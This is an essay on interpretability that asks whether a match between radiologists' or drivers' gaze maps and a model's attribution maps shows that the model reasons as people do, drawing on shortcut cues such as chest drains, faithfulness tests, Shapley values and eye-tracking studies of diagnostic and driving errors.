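# Whether matching human attention patterns shows that a model reasons the way people do

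## The claim that matching attention means matching reasoning

Researchers often study a neural network by comparing two heatmaps. One shows where people looked during a task, and the other estimates which parts of the same input drove the network's answer. When the two look alike, many researchers take this as a sign that the network reaches its answers roughly as people do. The comparison is common in medical imaging, driving research and work on language models.

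Suppose a radiologist and a model both correctly identify a pneumothorax on a chest X-ray. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung in which air has leaked into the space between the lung and the chest wall. An eye tracker shows that the radiologist looked mostly at the top of the left lung, and the model's heatmap is brightest in the same place. The question is what this match shows about how the model reached its answer.

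The radiologist had a good reason to look there, because in an upright patient the leaked air rises to the top and outer side of the lung. According to *Reading chest radiographs in the critically ill (Part I)*, it shows up as a thin white line with no lung markings beyond it. Lee, Jing and colleagues (*Seeing Through Experts' Eyes*, 2026) tracked the eyes of five radiologists over 41 chest X-rays and found that for pneumothorax their gaze concentrated on the top and the edges of the lungs.

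The model may have had a different reason. Doctors treat pneumothorax with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. *Free of choice on anterior and posterior chest tube position* describes how surgeons place the tube at the top of the chest cavity for this purpose, so a drain can lie in the same region as the disease. A model that has learned to detect drains will get many pneumothorax images right, and its heatmap will be bright at the top of the lung too. The drain is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in the training data without being the reason the answer is right. It doesn't help with patients who haven't been diagnosed yet, because they have no drain.

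Real models do this to varying degrees. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues cite an earlier classifier by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues that scored 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random image with the disease above a random image without it, so guessing would score 0.5. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports a similar loss of performance on two large public datasets when images with drains are removed. Pedersen and colleagues found a smaller gap when they trained their own classifier on top of MedCLIP, a model that had learned from X-rays and medical text. It scored 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. But this gap is hard to interpret, because three of the five images they inspected by eye were labelled "no drain"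 and had a visible drain.

### How researchers make the maps

A gaze map is a heatmap of where people's eyes rested on an image, usually weighted by time and smoothed. To make one, researchers film the viewer's eyes with infrared cameras, and software converts the footage into coordinates on the image. Wang and Vallejo (2026), in *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, used glasses that sample about 200 times a second. They drew a small disk at every gaze point, blurred the disks with a bell-shaped filter, and averaged the maps of ten viewers for each of 33 scenes. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, also weighted each fixation (a pause of the eyes on one spot) by how long it lasted. Neither method's finished map shows the order in which the eyes visited each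 place.

Some human attention maps are made without an eye tracker. In *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) had 501 radiologists and trainees drag a cursor over the regions they were attending to while they talked through a diagnosis. They state that this is not equivalent to gaze. The traces are closer to a rationale, meaning the words or regions that a person or a model gives as the reason for an answer.

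An attribution map is a heatmap or set of weights that estimates how much each part of the input contributed to a model's output. Researchers can't observe these contributions directly, so they calculate them, mostly in one of three ways.

Gradient-based methods ask how the output would change if something inside the model changed slightly. The best-known is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed for image networks whose later layers hold a stack of small grids, each recording where some learned pattern appeared. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the score for, say, "pneumothorax" with respect to each grid *A<sup>k</sup>*, averages it into a single weight *α<sub>k</sub>*, adds up the weighted grids, and sets negative totals to zero:

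map = max(0, Σ<sub>k</sub> *α<sub>k</sub>* *A<sup>k</sup>*)

The result is a coarse grid, 14 by 14 cells in two of the standard networks of the time. A chest film is about 35 centimeters wide, so each cell would be about 2.5 centimeters across and could contain part of both a drain and the lung edge.

Masking methods need no access to the model's internal workings. In RISE (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), the researcher hides random parts of the image many times and records the model's score each time. A pixel's importance is the average score over the masked images in which that pixel stayed visible.

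Attention weights are numbers inside some neural networks that set how much each part of the input feeds into a later step. They are convenient because researchers can read them off and draw them as a heatmap. But a network has many sets of them, so researchers have to choose which to report. Two of the captioning models that Christian and colleagues built had 32 sets each, and for those models they reported the set that best matched human fixations.

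Asking the model is different from all of these methods. Wang and Vallejo prompted GPT-4o, an OpenAI vision-language model (a model that takes images and text as input and produces text), to list the points where a person would look during ten seconds of viewing. The resulting forecast of human gaze may be good, but nothing ties those points to what the model uses when it answers some other question about the scene.

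Overlap is the similarity between the human map or rationale and the model's, often measured as a correlation. People do not agree perfectly with each other, so researchers compare a model's overlap with a human ceiling, which is the overlap between two people on the same task. This ceiling can be low. In the study by Christian and colleagues, the correlation between two viewers averaged only about 0.25 to 0.27.

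### Plausible and faithful explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish between an explanation's plausibility and its faithfulness. Plausibility is how closely the explanation matches what people find convincing or would give themselves. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model used. If the pneumothorax model relies on the drain, a map that highlights the drain is faithful even though it will strike a radiologist as wrong, and a map that highlights the edge of the lung is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model made the prediction. They think this may be the worst case, which makes sense because the judge has no reason to check the explanation.

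Overlap with a human map measures plausibility. Petsiuk and colleagues illustrated this with a classifier that answers "car" because it detects a road. An attribution map that correctly highlights the road scores lower when compared with a box that a person drew around the car.

Tests of faithfulness change the model's input rather than comparing its map with a human one. One common test, sufficiency, keeps only the highlighted parts and checks that the model's score stays about the same. Another, comprehensiveness, deletes the highlighted parts and checks that the score falls. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that these two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, so anyone who calls an explanation faithful needs to name the test. For example, suppose the model will answer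 "pneumothorax" if the image shows either the drain or the lung edge. A map that highlights only the drain does well on sufficiency but badly on comprehensiveness, because the lung edge is still there after the drain is deleted.

### Same region, same features, same process

"The model attends to what the radiologist attends to" can mean at least three things, and they differ a lot in strength.

The weakest version of the claim is that the model and the person use the same region, so changing the top of the lung, for example, may change both answers. If the two attention maps are accurate, their overlap is decent evidence for this version.

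A stronger claim is that the model and people use the same features within the region. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) includes instructions for an AI auditor that show what checking this involves. The audited model is a pneumothorax classifier whose training data had a drain in every positive case. For each internal feature, the auditor sees the X-ray patches where that feature fires most strongly. The auditor has to decide whether the feature responds to genuine evidence (the line at the lung's edge, an area without lung markings, a collapsed lung) or to a spurious cue, such as external hardware or the patient's position. It could not decide this just from knowing that the feature fires at the top of the lung.

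The strongest claim is that the model and the person follow the same decision process, meaning that they extract the same features and combine them in the same way and in the same order. Two readers can use the same feature and still follow different processes. For example, a skin fold sometimes produces a line on a chest X-ray that looks like a pneumothorax. A radiologist can tell the two apart by following the line, because a skin fold continues outside the chest. A model that scores each patch for line-like edges and adds up the scores would use the same line as the radiologist and give the same answer on a true pneumothorax, but it would get the skin fold wrong. A test set without skin folds would not reveal this difference.

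### The links in the inference

Getting from matching maps to a matching decision process takes three assumptions:

1. The gaze map records the human decision process.
2. The attribution map records the model's decision process.
3. Similar maps mean similar processes.

An eye tracker records where a person's eyes point. Researchers have to assume what the person took from that spot and what she did with it, and papers seldom spell out this assumption. An exception is *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026), which has a section on its "linking hypothesis", the reason to expect a model's attributions to be related to human gaze. The hypothesis is that people's gaze reflects how they process the sentence they are hearing, though the paper acknowledges considerable debate about the details. Asking people for their reasons does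 not solve the problem. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) notes that people can produce convincing reasons even for choices whose outcomes an experimenter has secretly switched.

There is also a long-running dispute about models, mostly over whether attention weights explain their predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that the weights in language models were frequently uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different weights could yield equivalent predictions. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that this depends on how explanation is defined, and that the alternative weights did poorly on a simple diagnostic test they devised. It seems that attention weights are sometimes informative, and that researchers have to check them in the model they are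 studying.

In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models on completing symbol sequences. Some of the models' attention heads, the components that each compute their own attention weights, gave more weight to the odd one out in a sequence, and people also looked at it more. Removing those heads did less damage to the models' performance, on average, than removing the same number of heads at random, so this human-like focus contributed little to their answers.

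Even if both maps were perfect, similar maps could still come from different processes, since attention to the drain and attention to the lung edge can highlight the same patch. A heatmap also gives each location only one number. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that methods that treat heatmaps as explanations assume the parts of an input contribute independently. Following a line to see whether it leaves the chest does not fit that assumption, and it is unclear how any heatmap could show it.

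### Who relies on the inference

Some clinicians judge models by where their heatmaps fall. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025) describes seven clinicians who reviewed heatmaps from a model that diagnoses a muscle disease. They complained that the highlights were broad and off-target. Five said they fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust. Their suspicion was reasonable, although the heatmaps could have been at fault rather than the model. Trusting a model because its heatmap highlights the right place is riskier, and it requires all three assumptions.

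Researchers also evaluate explanation methods by how well they agree with people. In the "pointing game", which Selvaraju and colleagues and Petsiuk and colleagues both used, an attribution map scores a hit if its brightest point falls inside a region a person marked.

Safety approval is another concern. Sharma and colleagues count more than 35 AI devices for chest X-rays that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by early 2026, and they argue that patient safety and regulatory oversight require understanding how such models reach their answers. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), Ryu and Wallraven compare driving models with people on accident prediction and gaze, and they call measuring the alignment between the two crucial for deployment. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) says attention-based steering models help verify whether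 a model's failures match plausible limits of human perception. *FocusDrive* (2026) prompts its model to act as the driver and trains it to name the one object that needs attention before it writes its explanation. The evaluation compares the model's predicted focus with human gaze on safety-critical scenes.

Radiology has the most explicit recent case. Lee and colleagues trained a vision-language model, GazeX, on radiologists' eye movements. They say it can "approximate the deeper visual reasoning employed by radiologists" and present it as a route to more trustworthy systems. *Seeing Like Radiologists* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach and calls gaze "a crucial cue for visual reasoning". Across all findings, the centers of GazeX's predicted gaze correlated with the radiologists' at 0.629 horizontally and 0.626 vertically, a clear improvement on a baseline model's 0.437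 and 0.370. The gains were especially large in a group of categories that included pneumothorax. But for that comparison Lee and colleagues gave both models the correct finding and asked only for the matching region. The correlations therefore show that GazeX has learned roughly where radiologists look once the diagnosis is known. A model could learn that and still diagnose pneumothorax from the chest drain used to treat it. Removing the gaze-based parts of the training did lower GazeX's diagnostic scores, so the gaze data helped, but its effect on missed findings and false alarms in clinical use has not been measured.

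## Whether shared focus can establish a shared process

Even if a gaze map and an attribution map were perfectly accurate and identical, the radiologist and the model could still reach different diagnoses for the next patient, because neither map shows the rule that links the visible signs to a diagnosis. Philosophers call this underdetermination: the same evidence fits several incompatible hypotheses.

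### Three rules behind one map

Three rules could score an X-ray from 0 to 1 using two cues for a pneumothorax, the white line and the area beyond it with no lung markings. The AND rule gives 1 only if both cues are present. The OR rule gives 1 if at least one is present. The averaging rule gives half a point for each cue. On an X-ray with both cues, all three rules give 1.

To draw an attribution map, a researcher has to divide that 1 between the cues. A popular way to do this is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) describes it as a procedure: put the features in a random order, add them one at a time, and credit each with the change in output when it arrives. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all the possible orders. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025),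 in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give the formula that SHAP, the best-known attribution method of this kind, uses for feature *j*:

Φ<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>J</sub> [ |J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J ∪ j) − v(J) ]

Here *d* is the number of features, *J* ranges over every set of features that excludes *j*, and *v(J)* is the model's output given only the features in *J*. With two cues there are two orders, each with weight one half.

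Under the AND rule, the cue added first changes nothing and the cue added second raises the score from 0 to 1. Each cue is second in one of the two orders, so each averages 0.5. Under the OR rule, the cue added first raises the score to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each cue again averages 0.5. Under the averaging rule, each cue adds 0.5 in both orders.

| Rule | Score with both cues | Credit to each cue | Score with one cue missing |
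|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Averaging | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Now suppose the radiologist follows the AND rule and the model follows the OR rule. She spends equal time looking at each cue, and the model's map gives the cues equal weight, so the overlap is perfect. But when an X-ray shows a line with lung markings that continue past it, the radiologist rules out a pneumothorax and the model reports one.

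The example treats a cue that hasn't been added yet as absent. In practice, SHAP usually replaces it with values from other images. If each cue appears independently in half of those images, the credit per cue becomes 0.375 under the AND rule, 0.125 under the OR rule and 0.25 under the averaging rule. But the two cues still get equal credit under each rule, and overall scale doesn't affect a correlation with a gaze map.

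Shapley values split the effect of any interaction equally among the features that take part in it, according to *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023). *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives an example with three independent features that each average zero, where the model computes X<sub>1</sub> + 2X<sub>2</sub>X<sub>3</sub>. When all three equal 1, each gets the same credit, although changing X<sub>2</sub> or X<sub>3</sub> moves the output twice as much as changing X<sub>1</sub>. *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (2023) describes a film review with the words "boring and disappointing", where the negative effect disappears only when both words are masked. A rationale in which a person marks both words likewise doesn't show whether one of them would have been enough.

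Researchers can recover the lost information for the model. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes that scores for groups of features can reveal synergy and redundancy, which single-feature values can't. The score for a pair of cues is v(both) − v(line) − v(bare area) + v(neither), which is +1 for the AND rule, −1 for the OR rule and 0 for the averaging rule. But a gaze map provides no such score for pairs, so researchers can't compare the model's score with a human one.

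### Same answers and same steps

Cognitive psychologists faced this problem when they began using computer programs as theories of thinking. In *What has language to do with perception?*, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that a procedure doesn't explain human behavior just because it generates similar behavior. He pointed out that a regression equation might predict the behavior too.

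In Pylyshyn's distinction, two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same output for every input, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, makes strong equivalence precise by requiring that every intermediate state of one procedure correspond to exactly one state of the other, and that the two procedures go through their corresponding states in the same order. The textbook *What Is Cognitive Psychology?* adds that the two systems must share basic operations, which is probably a stricter requirement than most people who compare heatmaps have in mind.

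Buller discusses a computer that outputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for the inputs 1 to 5, then 126 for the input 6. It is computing (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n, and the product is zero for the first five inputs. Someone who stopped testing at 5 would have concluded that the computer repeats its input. Even if further tests led them to the formula, they might still not know whether the computer finishes by adding n or by adding 2n − n, because these different steps always give the same result.

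The three scoring rules are not even weakly equivalent. They agree on X-rays with both cues or neither, so using only these as a test set is like testing the computer only up to 5. X-rays with a single cue would show which rule the model follows, but they might not show its steps. Two readers who follow the AND rule would give the same answer on every X-ray, even if one looks for the line first and stops if there isn't one, while the other starts with the bare area.

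The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which a system can be analyzed. The computational level covers the problem the system solves, and the evidence is its answers to a wide range of inputs, including unusual ones for which the candidate rules give different answers. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps the system uses. The implementation level covers its physical parts, such as neurons or chips, and the evidence comes from physiology or engineering. The claim that a model reasons as people do is mainly about the algorithmic level.

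*What Is Cognitive Psychology?* lists three kinds of evidence for that level, taken from Pylyshyn: which problems are harder, which errors the system makes, and what happens between input and output. Its example of the first kind is Sternberg's memory experiment, in which people memorized a short list and then said whether a given item was on it. A search that stops when it finds the item gives the same answers as one that always runs through the whole list. But if people stop early, each extra item on the list should add half as much time to a "yes" as to a "no". Sternberg's results fitted the full search.

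Timing is little help with a standard image network, which does the same amount of computation for every picture. Errors are more useful because researchers can check whether people and models fail on the same items. Gaze has the advantage of being evidence about what happens between input and output, but it is coarse evidence because a heatmap omits the order in which people looked at parts of the image.

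SHAP and RISE, the masking method, use only a model's outputs. If two models always give the same outputs for the same inputs, these methods will produce the same map for both, apart from sampling noise, however different the models' steps are. Grad-CAM and attention weights use the model's internal workings, so their maps could in principle differ between such models.

### Impossibility results for attribution maps

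Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some of the most popular methods for making attribution maps can fail at the basic task of showing how a model's output changes when a feature changes. One of their examples is determining whether a model uses a watermark on an X-ray to predict disease.

The main theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output on the example minus the model's average output on a baseline, which may be a set of other examples or a black image. It is linear if, for any model that adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the example.

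The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighborhood in question, as a black image usually does. Its other assumption is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behavior of interest near the example with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's output is sensitive to a feature, and she sees only the attribution for that feature. Her test has a sensitivity, the chance that it raises the alarm when the output does depend on the feature, and a specificity, the chance that it gives the all-clear when the output doesn't. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, in the worst case over possible models,

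specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss does equally well, with 0.5 for each.

In the simplest case, a model with one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the model's output on the example minus its average output on the baseline. Changing the output far from the example, while leaving it unchanged nearby, can shift that average and give the attribution any value. Two models can therefore behave in opposite ways near the example and have identical attributions.

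The worst case may not be typical of trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether attributions could predict whether a feature raises or lowers the output, and which features the output is sensitive to. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and two related methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

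I would be careful about carrying the image result over to gaze studies.

Each feature in those experiments was a single pixel, but gaze studies compare whole regions. Hiding the edge of a lung is a much bigger change than brightening one pixel, so a map that predicts the effect of one badly could still predict the effect of the other well. The theorem, however, extends to groups of features.

The theorem has other limits. Most attribution methods describe a linear model correctly, and plain gradients measure sensitivity perfectly if the change is small enough. The theorem doesn't cover Grad-CAM or attention weights because their values don't add up to a difference in output, although that doesn't make them reliable. A direct alternative is to repeatedly change the feature and rerun the model. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect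 a sensitive model more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, as long as the output can't change faster than the input.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, though attributions to whole groups can succeed.

Günther and colleagues consider all the models that would give the observed prediction, then keep only those that would also give the observed attribution. The attribution is informative if this narrows down what the model might predict on other inputs. For tabular data, they prove that SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but informative if the tree has only a few levels. An attribution is therefore more informative to someone who already knows that the model is simple.

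The pneumothorax example is similar. Suppose a researcher knows that the model follows the AND, OR, averaging or line-only rule. Equal credit for the line and the bare area eliminates the line-only rule, which would give the line 1 and the bare area 0, but it doesn't help her choose among the other three.

### The case against judging explanations by human agreement

Jacovi and Goldberg object to using human judgment at all when testing whether an explanation is faithful. People who could tell that an explanation matched the model's process would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can write a set of correct explanations to test against. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject tests that rely on human-provided labels, because those labels reflect what the model should have done, and an explanation method also has to work when the model is wrong.

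They don't accept usefulness as a test of faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights don't show which words the model used.

Jacovi and Goldberg also point out that many existing tests of faithfulness assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. In Pylyshyn's terms, this treats weak equivalence as strong equivalence. The computer that might add either n or 2n − n is a counterexample. Because any explanation loses something by simplifying the model, Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is rather than declare it faithful or unfaithful.

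Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, go further and recommend against using plausibility to evaluate or optimize explainable AI (XAI) methods. The practice is common. Among papers from 2014 to 2020 that proposed new methods, 68 of the 181 with a quantitative evaluation used plausibility, according to a review they cite.

Jin and colleagues argue that, for a given explanation, plausibility gives no further information about how transparent the model is. Anyone can compare a heatmap with a radiologist's without knowing anything about the network that produced it. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) similarly argues that the human knowledge in the comparison is independent of the model. Jin and colleagues add that choosing methods for their plausibility makes misleading explanations more likely,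 by which they mean convincing explanations of wrong predictions.

They also argue that human explanations can't serve as the correct answer because people and machines decide differently. This is less persuasive here because overlap studies are supposed to help find out whether they do, so researchers can't assume it from the start.

Both papers are mainly about grading explanation methods. Using overlap to learn about the model itself is more defensible, provided that researchers have first checked that the map is faithful to the model, without comparing it with human attention. Jin and colleagues accept that a score for finding the right region can measure a model's performance, though not the quality of an explanation method. They also accept that optimizing for plausible explanations may lead models to learn human-like features.

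Defenders of plausibility usually value it because it helps communication. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that an explanation must be plausible for people to understand it, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, keeps plausibility as a criterion partly because it makes explanations easier to accept and interpret. These are good reasons to care about plausibility, but they don't help establish whether a model decides as people do.

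### How much overlap is worth

The best reply to the underdetermination argument is that evidence only has to favor one hypothesis over another, not eliminate every rival. Buller likewise counts data as relevant to a choice between theories only if they discriminate between them. The likelihood ratio measures how well they do so. Here it is the probability of high overlap between human and model attention if the model shares the human process, divided by the probability of high overlap if it doesn't.

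The following numbers are invented. Before seeing any maps, a researcher thinks there is a 0.2 probability that a pneumothorax model shares the radiologists' process. If it does, the probability of high overlap is 0.9. If it doesn't, the probability is still 0.6, because the chest drain often lies in the region where radiologists look. After she finds high overlap, the probability of a shared process is

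(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 0.27

So overlap is evidence, but not much. Now suppose she chooses X-rays in which the drain lies well away from the lung edge. A model that relies on the drain will rarely match the radiologists on these, so the 0.6 falls to 0.1:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

The overlap score could be identical in the two studies. Only the choice of X-rays has changed.

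More X-rays of the original kind won't make up for this. Ten independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise the probability from 0.2 to about 0.94, but these results aren't independent. If the drain explains the overlap on one X-ray, it probably explains the overlap on the other nine.

A mismatch can be stronger evidence than a match. With the original numbers, low overlap has a probability of 0.1 under a shared process and 0.4 under a different one, so finding it would cut the probability of a shared process from 0.2 to about 0.06. This estimate depends on the quality of the maps. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) notes that an unreasonable-looking explanation may be the fault of the explanation method rather than the model, and if that happens often, the 0.1 figure is too low.

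Another reply is that 0.2 is too low a starting point, because similar tasks may push learners towards similar solutions. *What Is Cognitive Psychology?* describes an experiment by Dawson that modestly supports this. People and very simple neural networks learned how likely a reward was from combinations of cues. In some conditions the signal was both cues together, and in others it was exactly one cue. People were more accurate in the conditions where the networks also did better. Dawson took this as a reason to consider the network a plausible model of human learning.

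If such convergence is common, the researcher might start with a confidence of 0.5, and the weaker overlap result would raise it to 0.6. Most of her confidence would then come from the argument about learning rather than the maps. That argument also requires the tasks to be the same. A network that learns from patients who already have drains is solving a different problem from a radiologist diagnosing a new patient.

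Which test items are worth collecting depends on the rival explanation. If the model might be using a different cue, researchers need X-rays in which the two cues are far apart, such as a lung edge at the top of the chest and a drain near the bottom. If it might be applying a different rule to the same cues, they need X-rays with one cue missing, because when both are present the AND, OR and averaging rules split the credit equally wherever the cues are. When only the line is present, it gets a credit of 0 under the AND rule, 1 under the OR rule and 0.5 under the averaging rule. The model's scores differ by the same amounts, so researchers could skip the attribution map and look at the answers. These X-rays might also reveal something about the order of a radiologist's steps, because one who looks for the line first and doesn't find it has no reason to check the bare area.

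## What gaze, stated reasons and attribution maps each record

Real maps are less accurate than the ones in the underdetermination argument. Gaze, stated reasons and attribution maps can all fail to match the decision process, and in some cases researchers have measured how often this happens.

### Nodules that radiologists looked at and missed

Radiologists' mistakes help show what gaze records. If radiologists recognized everything they looked at, they would miss only things they hadn't looked at. In the 1970s, Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and Dennis Carmody tracked clinicians' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules, small round spots that can be early cancers. According to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, they counted a nodule as looked at if the gaze came within 2.8 degrees of it, about one and a half thumb-widths at arm's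 length. They then sorted the misses by how long the gaze stayed that close.

| Type of miss | What the eyes did | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|
| Search error | Never rested within 2.8 degrees of the nodule | About 30% |
| Recognition error | Rested there for less than 600 milliseconds | About 25% |
| Decision error | Rested there for more than 600 milliseconds | About 45% |

Researchers who tracked radiologists' eyes took a short look at a missed nodule to mean that the radiologist hadn't picked it out from the background. They took a long look to mean that she had picked it out but misjudged it, which is a decision error. In about 70% of all misses, the radiologist had looked at or near the nodule. A gaze map of a decision error would be bright over the nodule, much as it would be if the radiologist had reported it. The attribution map of a model that reported the nodule could therefore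 closely match the gaze map of a radiologist who came to the opposite conclusion.

The distinction between recognition and decision errors is unreliable. Abnormalities vary in how long they take to recognize, as *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* points out, so a single cut-off will put some misses in the wrong group. The radius is also an assumption. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, cite a later estimate by Kundel's group that the most effective field for finding nodules has a radius of 3.5 degrees, and an experiment with very brief exposures in which detection fell by half when the nodule was 5 degrees from the gaze point. But a wider radius would only turn some search errors into recognition or decision errors, which would strengthen the finding that radiologists had looked at most of what they missed.

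The proportions of search and decision errors vary with the type of image. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* describes a chest CT study in which readers made relatively few decision errors, and a virtual colonoscopy study in which they made almost no search errors. CT shows the body in slices, so ribs and blood vessels don't overlap the nodule, which probably makes the nodule easier to judge once the reader has found it.

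Viewing time is also hard to interpret. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer*, a review of the lung studies, found that readers looked longest at the spots they wrongly reported as nodules. Many gaze maps weight each location by viewing time, so the brightest patch on a map may be where the reader made a mistake.

### The gorilla in the CT scan

In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search five chest CT scans for nodules. In the last scan they had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule and visible across five slices. Twenty of the 24 didn't report it.

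Eye tracking showed that 12 of the 20 radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked straight at it, for an average of 547 milliseconds, according to the original paper. Wu and Wolfe report that the radiologists spent an average of nearly six seconds on the slices that contained the gorilla and 329 milliseconds looking at the gorilla itself. This lower average seems to include the eight who never looked at it. In Kundel's scheme, those eight made search errors and the other 12 mostly made recognition errors.

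Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, a failure to notice something in plain view while attending to something else. Wu and Wolfe argue that radiologists miss the gorilla because they are looking for small, round, white things, so their attention is set to the wrong shapes and shades. If so, what a person notices at a spot depends on what she is looking for, which a heatmap doesn't record.

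Wu and Wolfe accept that the gorilla is not an ideal model for cases such as a cancer that appears when a radiologist is checking for pneumonia, because she knows she might come across a cancer but has no reason to expect a gorilla. But *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found five radiology studies of this kind, and some used unexpected objects that would matter to a patient, such as a large breast mass.

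### Seeing without looking

People also use information from places they don't look at. Kundel and Nodine showed radiologists X-rays for 200 milliseconds, too briefly for them to move their eyes. The radiologists were still right about 70% of the time, compared with nearly perfect accuracy when they had unlimited time to view the same images.

Part of what radiologists pick up may have no particular location. Wu and Wolfe describe experiments by Evans and colleagues, who flashed mammograms for between a quarter of a second and two seconds. Radiologists could tell normal from abnormal cases at better than chance, but did no better than chance when asked to mark the most suspicious spot. They also beat chance when the image showed the breast opposite the one with cancer. Something in the general texture of the tissue seems to indicate the abnormality. A gaze map could not show a radiologist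 using this cue, because the cue is not in any one place.

Driving researchers have tested this more directly. Benjamin Wolfe's group at the University of Toronto Mississauga shows licensed drivers dashcam videos of near-collisions and asks them where the hazard is. In *How much visual field loss can you tolerate on the road?*, Zivli, Wee and colleagues (2025) used an eye tracker to remove a disk of the video wherever the driver was looking, so drivers could see the road only out of the corner of their eye. They adjusted the disk's size until the eight drivers got 80% of the answers right. That size was 6.80 degrees across, several times the width of the small central zone where vision is sharpest. A gaze map made with the disk in place would be brightest where drivers looked most, even though the disk hid each spot while they were looking at it.

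Zivli and colleagues also did the reverse and showed only a round window at the gaze point. Drivers needed a window 8.34 degrees across, which is about 6% of the video's area. Central vision therefore needs much less of the picture, which gives some support to gaze maps. *Peripheral and central vision in hazard localization with a gaze-contingent scotoma paradigm* likewise found that either kind of vision is enough by itself, and that people who did well with one tended to do well with the other.

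In normal viewing, drivers tend to look at the hazard. *Where and when do drivers look when searching for road hazards?* reports that 30 drivers were more likely to look directly at hazards they located correctly than at hazards they missed. Even on correct trials, the chance that a driver was looking at the hazard never exceeded 70% at any moment. Different drivers may have looked at different times, though, so more than 70% may have looked at it at some point. The masking experiments are better evidence that people can manage without looking at the hazard.

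### Looking without seeing on the road

Drivers can look straight at a hazard and still miss it, as with the missed nodule. Road safety researchers call this a looked-but-failed-to-see error, and they have not settled how common it is. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Did you look at the moose?*, tracked eight drivers over 262 videos and concluded that such errors were relatively rare. In the later study, with 30 drivers, they accounted for 40% of incorrect trials. The earlier conclusion seems to rest on where drivers looked on average, which can hide a sizeable minority of trials in which someone looked straight at the hazard. The later figure deserves more weight because it counts individual trials and comes from more people.

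Wee, Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Driver gaze behaviour when monitoring for road hazards*, showed 20 drivers 320 videos, sometimes while the drivers also did a visual task away from the road. Distracted drivers had never looked at about two-thirds of the hazards they missed. But distraction also made drivers less accurate even on the hazards they did look at.

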